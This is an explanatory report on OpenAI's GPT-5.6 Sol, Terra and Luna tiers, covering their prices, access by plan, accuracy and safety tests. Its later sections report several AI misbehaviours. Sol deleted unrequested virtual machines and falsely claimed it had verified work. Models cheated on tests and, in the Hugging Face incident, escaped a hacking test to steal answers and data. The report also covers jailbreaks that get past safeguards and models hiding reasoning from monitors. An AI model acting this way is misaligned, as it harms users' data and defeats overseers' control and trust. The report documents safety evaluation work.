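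At its launch price, Luna would have cost about four times as much as MiniMax-M3. The 80% cut made it slightly cheaper than MiniMax-M3 and brought it into the price range of the cheapest Chinese models. A cut of 20% or 30% would have left it far more expensive than them. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to compete with these models on price, because their prices may have been different in July and the models differ in ability and token use.

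Luna also became competitive on price with small American models. Willison found that it now cost less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and moved one of his demonstration sites from that model to Luna. Luna's input price was now a fifth of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

OpenAI may also have expected lower prices to create more demand. It would have to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue, but the price of an agent's many small steps can decide whether a company uses one at all. The head of AI at Replit, a programming software company, told OpenAI that Luna had made uses practical that Replit hadn't expected to build for a long time. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* (2026) argues that OpenAI was encouraging customers to divide their work between Luna and Sol. The example job supports this reading, because the July cut halved the cost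 of the mixed version even though Sol's price didn't change.

OpenAI most likely priced Luna well above its running cost at launch, then gave up much of that margin to compete for high-volume work. The new price was almost identical to GPT-5.4 nano's, so the cut largely undid the increase that came with Luna. Efficiency gains would have made the cut easier to afford. OpenAI hasn't published Luna's running cost, so it could also have been selling the model at a loss to win customers. But it priced GPT-6 Luna even lower in September and told VentureBeat that the new price was permanent, which makes a short-term loss less likely.

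Luna's large price cut also accounts for much of the progress OpenAI advertised. On 30 July, OpenAI said that Luna could match the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task and nearly nine times their speed. At its launch price, Luna would have cost about 30% as much per task as those models.

Sol's price cut in August looks more like a response to the market. OpenAI again mentioned efficiency, but the offer was for only three months, and a lasting fall in costs would have justified a longer cut. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for frontier GPT-5.6 Sol model* (2026) attributed the cut to growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese developers. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep developers on its models until the release of GPT-6, which was only weeks away.

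## Who could use which tier in ChatGPT, Codex and the API?

From 9 July 2026, developers could use any of the three GPT-5.6 models through the API. In ChatGPT, paying users chatted with Sol and could choose any tier for office work and programming. Free users got Terra for office work and programming, but they had no GPT-5.6 model in ordinary chats until August, when OpenAI gave them Luna.

ChatGPT's individual plans are Free, Go ($8 a month), Plus and Pro, and its main plans for organisations are Business and Enterprise. The table shows what OpenAI offered at the public release and after an update announced on 6 August.

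| Product and plan | 9 July 2026 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: Free and Go | GPT-5.5 Instant | Luna, with a Think button |
| Chat: Plus | Sol at medium effort and above | Updated Sol, for quick answers too |
| Chat: Pro | Sol at medium effort and above; Sol Pro | Updated Sol, for quick answers too; Sol Pro |
| Chat: Business | Sol at medium effort and above | No change announced |
| Chat: Enterprise | Sol at medium effort and above; Sol Pro | No change announced |
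| ChatGPT Work: Free and Go | Terra | Same |
| ChatGPT Work: Plus and Business | Sol, Terra or Luna, up to max | Same |
| ChatGPT Work: Pro and Enterprise | Sol, Terra or Luna, up to max; ultra | Same |
| Codex: Free and Go | Terra | Same |
| Codex: all paid plans from Plus up | Sol, Terra or Luna, up to max; ultra | Same |
| API | Sol, Terra and Luna | Same |

### Different rules for Chat, Work and Codex

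Paying users had much less choice in Chat than in Work and Codex. They couldn't switch from Sol to Terra or Luna in Chat, so anyone who wanted Luna's speed had to use another product. Sol also started at medium effort in Chat, but until August they could still use GPT-5.5 Instant for instant replies.

Free and Go users could use Terra for programming in Codex, but they got the older model for ordinary questions in Chat. Axios called the arrangement a "maze of choices".

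OpenAI hasn't explained why it gave these users Terra instead of the cheaper Luna for longer jobs. One possible reason is that Terra was better at operating a computer and at finding passages in long inputs. An agent that gets stuck can use a lot of tokens without finishing anything, so Luna might not have saved OpenAI much money.

The rules for the highest settings were also uneven. OpenAI said anyone with GPT-5.6 in Work or Codex could use max after turning it on in settings. Read literally, this includes free users running Terra, although OpenAI mentions a choice of effort levels only for paid plans. Plus and Business subscribers could use ultra in Codex but not in Work. Ultra's extra token use would be a reason to restrict it, but doesn't explain the difference between the two products.

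According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6*, Pro, Enterprise and Edu (education) users got ChatGPT Work on 9 July, and Plus and Business users had to wait a few days. But it was available immediately in the desktop app, even on the free plan. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, rolls out GPT-5.6 model family* also reported that the desktop app included Chat, Work and Codex on every plan. So for a few days, a free user with the desktop app could use Work, but a Plus subscriber who only used ChatGPT in a browser could not.

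Sol Pro was at first available only to Pro and Enterprise subscribers, but OpenAI had added Business by early December. On the $100 Pro plan, Sol Pro and the newer GPT-6 Pro share one weekly allowance. On the $200 Pro plan, Sol Pro has its own daily allowance, so subscribers can use it after reaching GPT-6 Pro's weekly limit. They have to select it themselves, because ChatGPT automatically switches to GPT-5.6 at medium effort.

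### Access for developers

API access did not depend on a subscription plan. All API developers could use any of the three models, which only selected partners could do during the limited preview. Users still had to verify their identity with OpenAI for some cybersecurity work.

Developers could also get all three models through Amazon Bedrock. On 30 July, AWS listed Terra and Luna in three US regions (Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon). Bedrock customers use the same Responses API as OpenAI's customers, so moving software between the two services should take little work. Notebookcheck (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 was also available in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, from 9 July.

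### What changed in August

On 6 August, OpenAI announced that Luna would replace GPT-5.5 Instant that week as the default model for Free and Go users. The following week, these users would get unlimited text chats and a Think button, which gives Luna more time for hard questions.

In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed limited messages and limited access to GPT-5.5 Instant on the Free plan. OpenAI later dropped its limits on text chats for free users, who would no longer have to wait for a reset before continuing a conversation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users*. OpenAI kept its limits on file uploads, images and other tools, and it could still restrict accounts it suspected of abuse.

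The update also made Go less attractive. In June, Go's advantages over the Free plan included more messages and more access to the default model. Once both plans had unlimited text chats with Luna, the main advantages left from June were more uploads, more image creation and longer memory.

OpenAI had cut Luna's API price by 80% a week earlier. A chat message with 1,000 input tokens and a 500-token reply would then have cost 0.08 cents on Luna and 2 cents on Sol, or 25 times as much. API prices aren't OpenAI's own costs, but a difference this large probably helps explain why the unlimited chats came with Luna.

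Plus and Pro users got the updated Sol on 6 August, for both instant replies and longer reasoning. They could now choose the effort level with a slider that was already available in Work. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, without the change of tone that came with switching models.

The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* questioned whether the slider would help. Users had largely ignored the earlier model switcher, and The Decoder thought picking the right model had probably mattered much more than choosing among five reasoning levels.

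OpenAI also trained the updated Sol to give shorter, more direct answers. In OpenAI's example, someone asks whether they can cycle across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant gives a bulleted forecast of rain, wind and temperature, then adds warnings about mist and surf. Sol answers that the rider should stay dry but will face a headwind, and suggests a light extra layer.

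OpenAI added training against romantic roleplay with users it believes are under 18, and against presenting ChatGPT to them as a substitute for real relationships.

### One name for two models

Only Chat received the updated Sol, as MacRumors (2026) also noted, while Work and Codex kept the July version. A Plus subscriber who used GPT-5.6 Sol in both Chat and Codex could therefore be using two different models in the same desktop app.

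Luna also had two versions, but few people would have used both. Free and Go users had the August version in Chat and no Luna in Work or Codex. Users on other paid plans could choose the July version in Work and Codex but couldn't select Luna in Chat.

OpenAI found little difference in ability between the July and August versions of Sol. In the August system card, the August version scored slightly lower on two tests of biological design. It scored 5.27% on predicting which proteins would bind to a target, compared with 7.6% for the July version, and 12.55% on designing DNA sequences, compared with 13.7%. OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores. It considered the two versions similar enough that it did not repeat its tests of AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

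The versions probably differed mainly in how they wrote and how well they used sources, so OpenAI's August figures on factual errors may not apply to the version in Work and Codex. The August version was also harder for outsiders to test because it wasn't available to them through the API, which automated benchmarks usually use.

### How much more accurate were the new models?

OpenAI tested the August models on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. It reported that answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and about 68% less common with Sol.

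These are relative reductions, so their practical effect depends on how often GPT-5.5 Instant made mistakes, which OpenAI didn't state in its announcement. If 50 of every 100 GPT-5.5 Instant answers contained an error, 19 of Luna's and 16 of Sol's would. If only 10 did, the number would be 3 or 4 for both new models.

According to the system card, OpenAI chose difficult questions for the test on which a model was likely to make things up. Another language model with web access then checked the answers for factual errors. OpenAI warns that the results don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in normal use. The grading model could also have missed errors or marked correct statements as wrong, and OpenAI's description of the test doesn't include the grader's error rate.

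Luna did much less well on OpenAI's two other sets of prompts, reducing errors by roughly 30% on each. One set represented ordinary ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, and the other came from conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Sol reduced errors by roughly 60% on all three sets.

The announcement therefore used the set on which Luna looked best. OpenAI calls the fact-heavy conversations its primary set, and they are probably closer to what most free users ask. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 50 of 100 answers in these conversations, Luna would make them in about 35 and Sol in about 20. Luna still improved on GPT-5.5 Instant, but it was much further behind Sol than 62% and 68% suggest.

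The results on health questions are similar. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of health conversations, and the Professional version covers questions from clinicians. The scores below are out of 100. OpenAI adjusted them for length because longer answers tend to score higher.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | Luna (August) | Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
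| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Luna beat GPT-5.5 Instant on all three tests. On HealthBench Professional, though, Sol's improvement was almost three times as large.

### Did free users lose access to the best reasoning?

The Decoder wrote in a headline that OpenAI was restricting free users to its weakest model. OpenAI called this "not accurate", saying that Luna was a step up from GPT-5.5 Instant and that free users could do more than before. The Decoder revised its article to make the improvement clearer but kept its main criticism, that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. The Think button makes Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch to a stronger model.

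Free users previously had more access to reasoning models. Benj Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5 free to all ChatGPT users* that GPT-5 was the first reasoning model OpenAI had given them. Somatirtha, citing Wired, reports in *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model* that OpenAI later moved Free and Go users to GPT-5.2 Instant and stopped automatically sending their harder questions to a reasoning model. By June 2026, OpenAI's pricing page advertised advanced reasoning with GPT-5.5 Thinking as a benefit of Plus.

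The August update didn't take frontier reasoning away from free users. The Decoder acknowledged that the restriction wasn't new, though its headline implied otherwise. OpenAI was right that free users were better off than in July.

But OpenAI's reply compares Luna only with the model it replaced, while The Decoder was mainly comparing free users with paying ones. The Decoder said the difference in quality was hard to miss in its tests, and that many people don't realise it exists because they assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT." OpenAI's own results also support a difference in quality, since Luna removed only about half as many errors as Sol did on the fact-heavy conversations.

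More reasoning could narrow the gap between Luna and Sol, but on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Luna at its highest setting scored below Sol at medium effort, which Plus subscribers could select in Chat. OpenAI hasn't said which effort level the Think button uses, so free users may not have been getting Luna's best results.

Free users could use Terra in Codex, and Terra was close to OpenAI's best model of a few months earlier, so The Decoder's claim that they had no access to frontier reasoning also needs qualifying. But they could not use Terra in Chat, and someone with a question about a medical bill is unlikely to ask it in a programming tool.

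### Access since August

OpenAI's help page from early December still lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for Free and Go users and as the model behind Think. It also says that Luna "is becoming" the default, so some of the text probably dates from August and may be out of date. The page lists Terra for Free and Go users in Codex but no longer in Work. OpenAI may have removed that access, or it may only have left it off the page, which also says that availability in Work and Codex hasn't changed.

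Paying users can still select GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat alongside the newer GPT-6 models. According to the help page, Plus subscribers are limited to high effort, while Pro, Business and Enterprise users can also choose extra high. Paying users still cannot select Terra or Luna in Chat, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* confirms for Business plans.

Free users still have the older Terra. In its release notes for 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Terra for Work and Codex on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, but not on Free or Go.

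## Do the risks and safeguards differ between the tiers?

OpenAI gave Sol, Terra and Luna the same risk ratings, even though Sol is far better than Luna at exploiting software flaws. Terra falls between them in cybersecurity but is almost as good as Sol at AI research. All three models have several layers of safeguards, and Luna lacks only one that the others have. OpenAI ran most of its tests for unwanted behaviour, such as deleting files without permission, on Sol alone, so it is harder to tell how the tiers differ in this respect.

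### The Preparedness Framework ratings

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards each rating requires. The GPT-5.6 system card defines the top two ratings roughly as follows.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help |
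| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |

OpenAI rated all three models High, but not Critical, in both categories. It rated all three below High in AI self-improvement, which the framework also covers, but the card doesn't define that threshold. OpenAI gave the same ratings in the preview edition of 26 June 2026. In August, it kept the same ratings and safeguards for the updated versions of Sol and Luna.

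Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI had never rated the smaller models of a family High in any category.

The High rating in biology is partly a precaution. OpenAI thinks a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and compared the results with human experts' results. The best GPT-5.6 score passed the threshold on three of the four, though OpenAI suspects that two have become too easy to be informative. Terra had the highest score on one of them, 84.1% against a threshold of 80%, if refusals count as correct.

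None of the models passed any of the three tests for Critical, which involve designing or assessing proteins, DNA and virus shells. Sol scored below the 30% threshold on predicting which proteins would bind to a target. It scored 0.529 on the virus shell test, which is below the threshold of 0.6 and almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.528.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol before its release. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that its judgement had important limits.

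OpenAI tested only Sol to rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity. It gave Sol a large amount of computing power and had it look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol worked for days and found credible flaws, but it didn't produce a complete working attack. OpenAI then reasoned that Terra and Luna must also be below Critical, since they are smaller and did worse on related tests. That inference is fair in cybersecurity, where Sol led on every test that OpenAI published by tier, but it would be weaker in AI research, where Terra sometimes did better than Sol.

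### Cybersecurity scores

The table gives the percentage scores OpenAI published on 9 July 2026. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same results.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | Break into practice systems with deliberate weaknesses | 96.7 | 91.8 | 85.2 | 88.1 |
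| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser software and prove they are real | 71.2 | 57.7 | 48.9 | 45.8 |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into increasingly powerful attacks | 73.5 | 52.9 | 33.2 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into complete, working attacks | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.4 | 15.1 |

The smaller models fall further behind as the tests get closer to a complete attack. Luna's score was 88% of Sol's on the capture-the-flag challenges, but 45% of Sol's on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, and 37% of Sol's on ExploitGym, which doesn't.

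Terra beat GPT-5.5 on all four tests. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity, so a lower rating for Terra would have been hard to justify. Luna scored below GPT-5.5 on three of the tests, but on the capture-the-flag challenges it beat GPT-5.4, which was also rated High. The High band therefore includes both Luna and a model that succeeds almost three times as often on ExploitGym.

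Sol's 33.7% on ExploitGym isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 15.1%, though, because Sol's runs could last up to six hours and GPT-5.5's only up to two. With the two-hour limit, Sol scored 24.9%. OpenAI's table doesn't give the limit for Terra or Luna.

Sol's scores had also shifted by September 2026, when OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, 79.1% on SEC-Bench Pro and 30.3% on ExploitGym. Astra scored higher on all three, with 100% on ExploitBench. Changes of three to eight points for the same model suggest that small gaps on these tests don't mean much, but the gaps between Sol and Luna are much larger.

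Outside testers also examined only Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak security, once it was inside and had been told to attack. AISI added that real networks are larger and more complicated than its simulations. Irregular, a security company, judged Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger.

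### Is Terra a lower-risk model?

The middle tier's risk falls roughly between those of the other two tiers in cybersecurity, where it is somewhat above that of the flagship of two months earlier, but not in AI research. OpenAI's RSI Index combines several tests of tasks that could help to build better AI systems. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. The July scores below are again percentages, except for the index itself.

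| Test | What the model has to do | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | 68.3 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 50 |
| KernelGen 1P | Speed up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model faster | 9.69 | 14.5 | 1.66 | 2.65 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing model within five hours | 50.3 | 51.5 | 29.6 | 38.8 |
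| RSI Index | Combined score | 57.9 | 56.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |

Terra beat Sol on two of the four tests. On research debugging the two were practically tied, since the half-point difference is less than one of the test's 41 bugs. Sol had a clear lead only in writing low-level code. Luna was far behind both and about level with GPT-5.5.

OpenAI doesn't explain why Terra did so well. One possible reason is that higher effort can lower scores on this kind of work. According to the system card, models at high effort sometimes optimised too narrowly for the test they could see, which was poor research practice and lowered their scores on PostTrainBench Lite.

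These results don't put Terra close to fully automating AI research. The best human solution on NanoGPT scores 72.38%, five times Terra's score. OpenAI also notes that the test uses a single chip and is weak evidence of the ability to plan and run the training of a leading model. METR judged that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

Still, a company or government that applied strict rules only to flagship models would miss most of Sol's AI research ability in the lower tiers, as well as a model that is better at hacking than GPT-5.5. At launch, Terra cost half as much per token as Sol, so an attacker could afford twice as many attempts. Extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes complete the task.

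Even free users had access to Terra in Codex. OpenAI doesn't seem to have treated it as low-risk, because it gave Terra the same ratings and new monitoring system as Sol.

### Which safeguards vary by model?

OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards, so a request that gets past one may still fail at another. It trains all three models to refuse dangerous requests. It also scans their conversations in two stages. A fast classifier, a small program that sorts text by topic, looks for biology and cybersecurity and sends anything suspicious to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's conversations and can restrict or ban the user.

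Only Sol and Terra have the new layer of activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers inside a model as it works, not just the text it produces. If the pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to continue. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model. It says it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities, which is presumably why Luna doesn't have the classifiers.

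The models' own refusals hardly differ. In OpenAI's biology tests, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe prompts, Terra to 95% and Luna to 94.6%. All three did slightly worse than GPT-5.5, which responded safely to 95.8%, but they were less likely to refuse harmless questions. Sol and Luna answered 98.9% of these and Terra 97.8%, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, although it properly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts, but with help from filters outside the model. OpenAI says its own biology filters were off during SecureBio's assessment, so the released product probably blocks more than 66%.

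On deliberately difficult examples, the scanning system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI doesn't break these results down by tier.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that defeat the safeguards on many different tasks. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, and OpenAI reduced this to zero before release. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more like them. AISI had inside information about the safeguards that a real attacker would lack, so its results don't show how quickly an outsider could do the same, but they do show that the safeguards are better at slowing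 attackers down than at keeping them out.

### Ten times more blocking

OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its previous models. It gives no such figure for Terra or Luna.

The word "potentially" matters because a security engineer checking whether a flaw is real may send much the same request as a criminal who wants to exploit it. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests it blocks or what share of them are legitimate, so the tenfold increase could mean that the safeguards stop many more attackers or that they mostly get in the way of more defenders. OpenAI accepts that the safeguards create friction for legitimate users. In June, it also warned that some requests would take longer because the system might pause an answer to review it.

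OpenAI argues that too much blocking is a security risk because it can keep defenders from testing and repairing their systems, while attackers can still use other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download. The company still decided to start with strict safeguards and loosen them as it learned from real use.

To reduce the inconvenience, OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked request on a less capable model. If Sol's safeguards stop a programmer from checking a login page for security flaws, for example, a weaker model can probably still find the common mistakes, though it may miss a subtle flaw that Sol would have found. The weaker model would also be less useful to someone planning a sophisticated attack. OpenAI didn't name the fallback models in its July documents, but if Terra is one of them, some blocked requests can be retried on a model that is better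 at hacking than GPT-5.5 was.

### Access for verified users

People who need more than this can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens some restrictions for verified defenders. Individuals must prove their identity, and organisations can apply for whole teams. Members can use the models to confirm that a flaw is real, analyse malware, build systems that detect attacks, and test fixes. OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous requests.

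OpenAI required individual members to protect their accounts by 1 September 2026 with hardware-backed passkeys, a form of login that is hard to steal. Members who didn't would go back to ordinary access. The requirement makes sense because a stolen account would give an attacker the same privileges as its owner.

Trusted Access for Biology Research is a similar programme, but only for organisations. OpenAI checks the institution and its planned use before allowing work that could also have harmful applications.

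### Alignment results by tier

Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its users and developers intend. A careless model can lose a user's data even when the request is innocent. OpenAI published a few alignment results for all three tiers in July 2026. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each model behaved as it should.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
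| Doesn't overwrite the user's changes | 83 | 81 | 73 | 88 |
| Doesn't overwrite them and also completes the task | 44 | 37 | 32 | 44 |
| Handles confirmation properly in general computer use | 93 | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| Resists malicious instructions in search results and tool output | 91 | 94.6 | 89.7 | Not published |
| Doesn't produce forbidden gore | 70.8 | 60 | 58.5 | 80 |

In a test that OpenAI designed to be difficult, Luna overwrote a user's work in 27% of cases, compared with 17% for Sol. The rates would be lower in normal use, but the difference matters for anyone who follows OpenAI's suggestion to plan a job with Sol and have Luna edit the files. A backup or separate copy of the code would make Luna's mistakes much less damaging.

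Sol was also the best of the three at avoiding gore and Luna the worst, although all three did worse than GPT-5.5. But Terra was the best at resisting malicious instructions, and the models handled confirmations almost identically.

OpenAI also tested whether Sol and Terra could control their written reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that is good at this might hide its plans from a monitor. With about 5,000 tokens of reasoning, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's ability was similar to older models'. Both are still very poor at controlling their reasoning, as OpenAI wants them to be.

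The most worrying results concern only Sol. OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work and found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, Sol reported that it had verified an equation when it knew it had not.

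OpenAI says such behaviour is still rare and suspects that the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest effort levels. If so, the risk may depend on the effort setting as well as the tier, and Terra or Luna at max effort might have similar problems. OpenAI hasn't published a test of this.

In outside testing, AISI saw no confirmed case in which Sol sabotaged AI safety research on its own initiative. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found no evidence that Sol was substantially more likely than earlier models to scheme in a catastrophic way. Sol tried to cheat in 12% of AISI's samples from hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR, however, found more cheating from Sol than from any other public model.

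### Which models were involved in the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test of hacking ability. Without being told to, they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they looked for the answers to the test.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A week later it added that the unreleased model was an internal research prototype never meant for the public, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part.

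OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, clarifies that the prototype, which was comparable in scale to Sol, was responsible for most of the intrusion. Sol repeated part of it and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Neither account mentions Terra or Luna, but that is weak evidence of how they would have behaved in the same position.

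The models were running with weaker refusals and without the classifiers that monitor them in OpenAI's products, so the incident doesn't show that an ordinary customer could have used Sol in this way. But those safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from misusing a model, and here the models went too far on their own. OpenAI had described the same excessive persistence in the system card on 9 July, just before the attack on Hugging Face began.

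AISI also ran Sol in a separate test, in which agents were allowed to attack only certain simulated networks. OpenAI says two of the 19 events identified in that test involved Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. AISI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity classifiers for this test too.

### The scope test

OpenAI later created a test based on lessons from the incident. It gives a model a hacking task that is very hard or impossible and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. It published no results for GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna.

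The test behind the 48% figure puts Sol under unusual pressure and leaves out the protections that customers get, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Sol oversteps in normal use. Astra's perfect score also needs caution. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't prove that the model is reliable elsewhere. The card also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it, so its misbehaviour may be harder to detect. Good behaviour matters more for Astra than for Sol, because Astra is the first OpenAI model with a Critical rating in cybersecurity.

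Astra also did better than Sol in OpenAI's other comparisons, but by a smaller margin. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. In a test of computer tasks chosen to provoke mistakes, Sol misbehaved 22% of the time and Astra 2.4%. When OpenAI added an automatic reviewer that can reject an agent's actions, Sol's rate fell to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%, closing most of the gap.

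## What happened to the tiers when GPT-6 arrived?

OpenAI kept all three names, but Sol was its top model for only eight weeks after the public release. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra above it. OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna on 22 September, at no more than half the old prices. It did not release a GPT-6 version of Terra, but released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

### Seven models in eleven weeks

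The table lists the releases with their API prices in dollars per million tokens, input first. The last column shows what the earlier example, a shop answering 100 customer complaints, would cost at these prices. In late August, the same job cost $8 on GPT-5.6 Sol, $4.40 on Terra and $0.44 on Luna.

| Released in 2026 | Model | Price | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $20.00 |
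| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.00 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $2.00 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16.00 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.00 |

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, as it had with GPT-5.6 in June. It planned to extend access to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and to the API over the following days. Enterprise administrators had to switch it on for their staff.

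OpenAI had also meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment. The day after the Reuters report, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, the first 6.1 model to reach the public (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). It was available in ChatGPT Work and Codex that day, but not yet in Chat.

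### A tier above Sol

"Astra" is Latin for "stars", so the name fits with Sol, Terra and Luna (Sun, Earth and Moon). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that people might one day see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Franzen wrote that Astra was for the most complex projects and the harder scientific problems, Sol for complex work that people do repeatedly, and Luna for well-defined jobs such as summarising.

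In the scores OpenAI published with Astra, the new tier's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely. Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at the command line, while Sol scored 22.4%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%. The gap was much smaller on the life-science tasks in LifeSciBench, where Astra led by 60.3% to 59.9%. It also led by only 74.1% to 72.7% on the long engineering jobs in DeepSWE, so someone who used Sol mainly for programming might not have noticed a difference.

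Astra was faster than Sol at operating a computer. On an offline version of OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

Astra was certainly OpenAI's top model, but how it ranked against other companies' models depended on the test. OpenAI introduced it as the most intelligent model in the world, yet OpenAI's own table of results shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by 65.7 to 61.2.

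OpenAI may have wanted a tier above Sol to compete with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Willison pointed out that Astra cost exactly as much per token as those two models, and saw it as OpenAI's competitor to them. OpenAI had no model in that price range when GPT-5.6 launched.

### How Sol moved to the middle

In June, OpenAI called Sol its flagship and Terra a balanced model for everyday work. By November, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommended Astra for the hardest projects and described Sol as an "efficient, versatile model for everyday work", the role Terra had in June.

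The phrase "everyday work" is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI uses it for more than one tier. In September, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* recommended GPT-6.1 Sol for important everyday work and GPT-6 Luna for everyday work at scale.

GPT-5.6 Sol launched in July at $5 for input and $30 for output, while GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10. OpenAI was then charging nearly the same for GPT-5.6 Terra, at $2 and $12. GPT-6 Sol also cost the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, whereas in July Terra was the tier priced like a Sonnet model.

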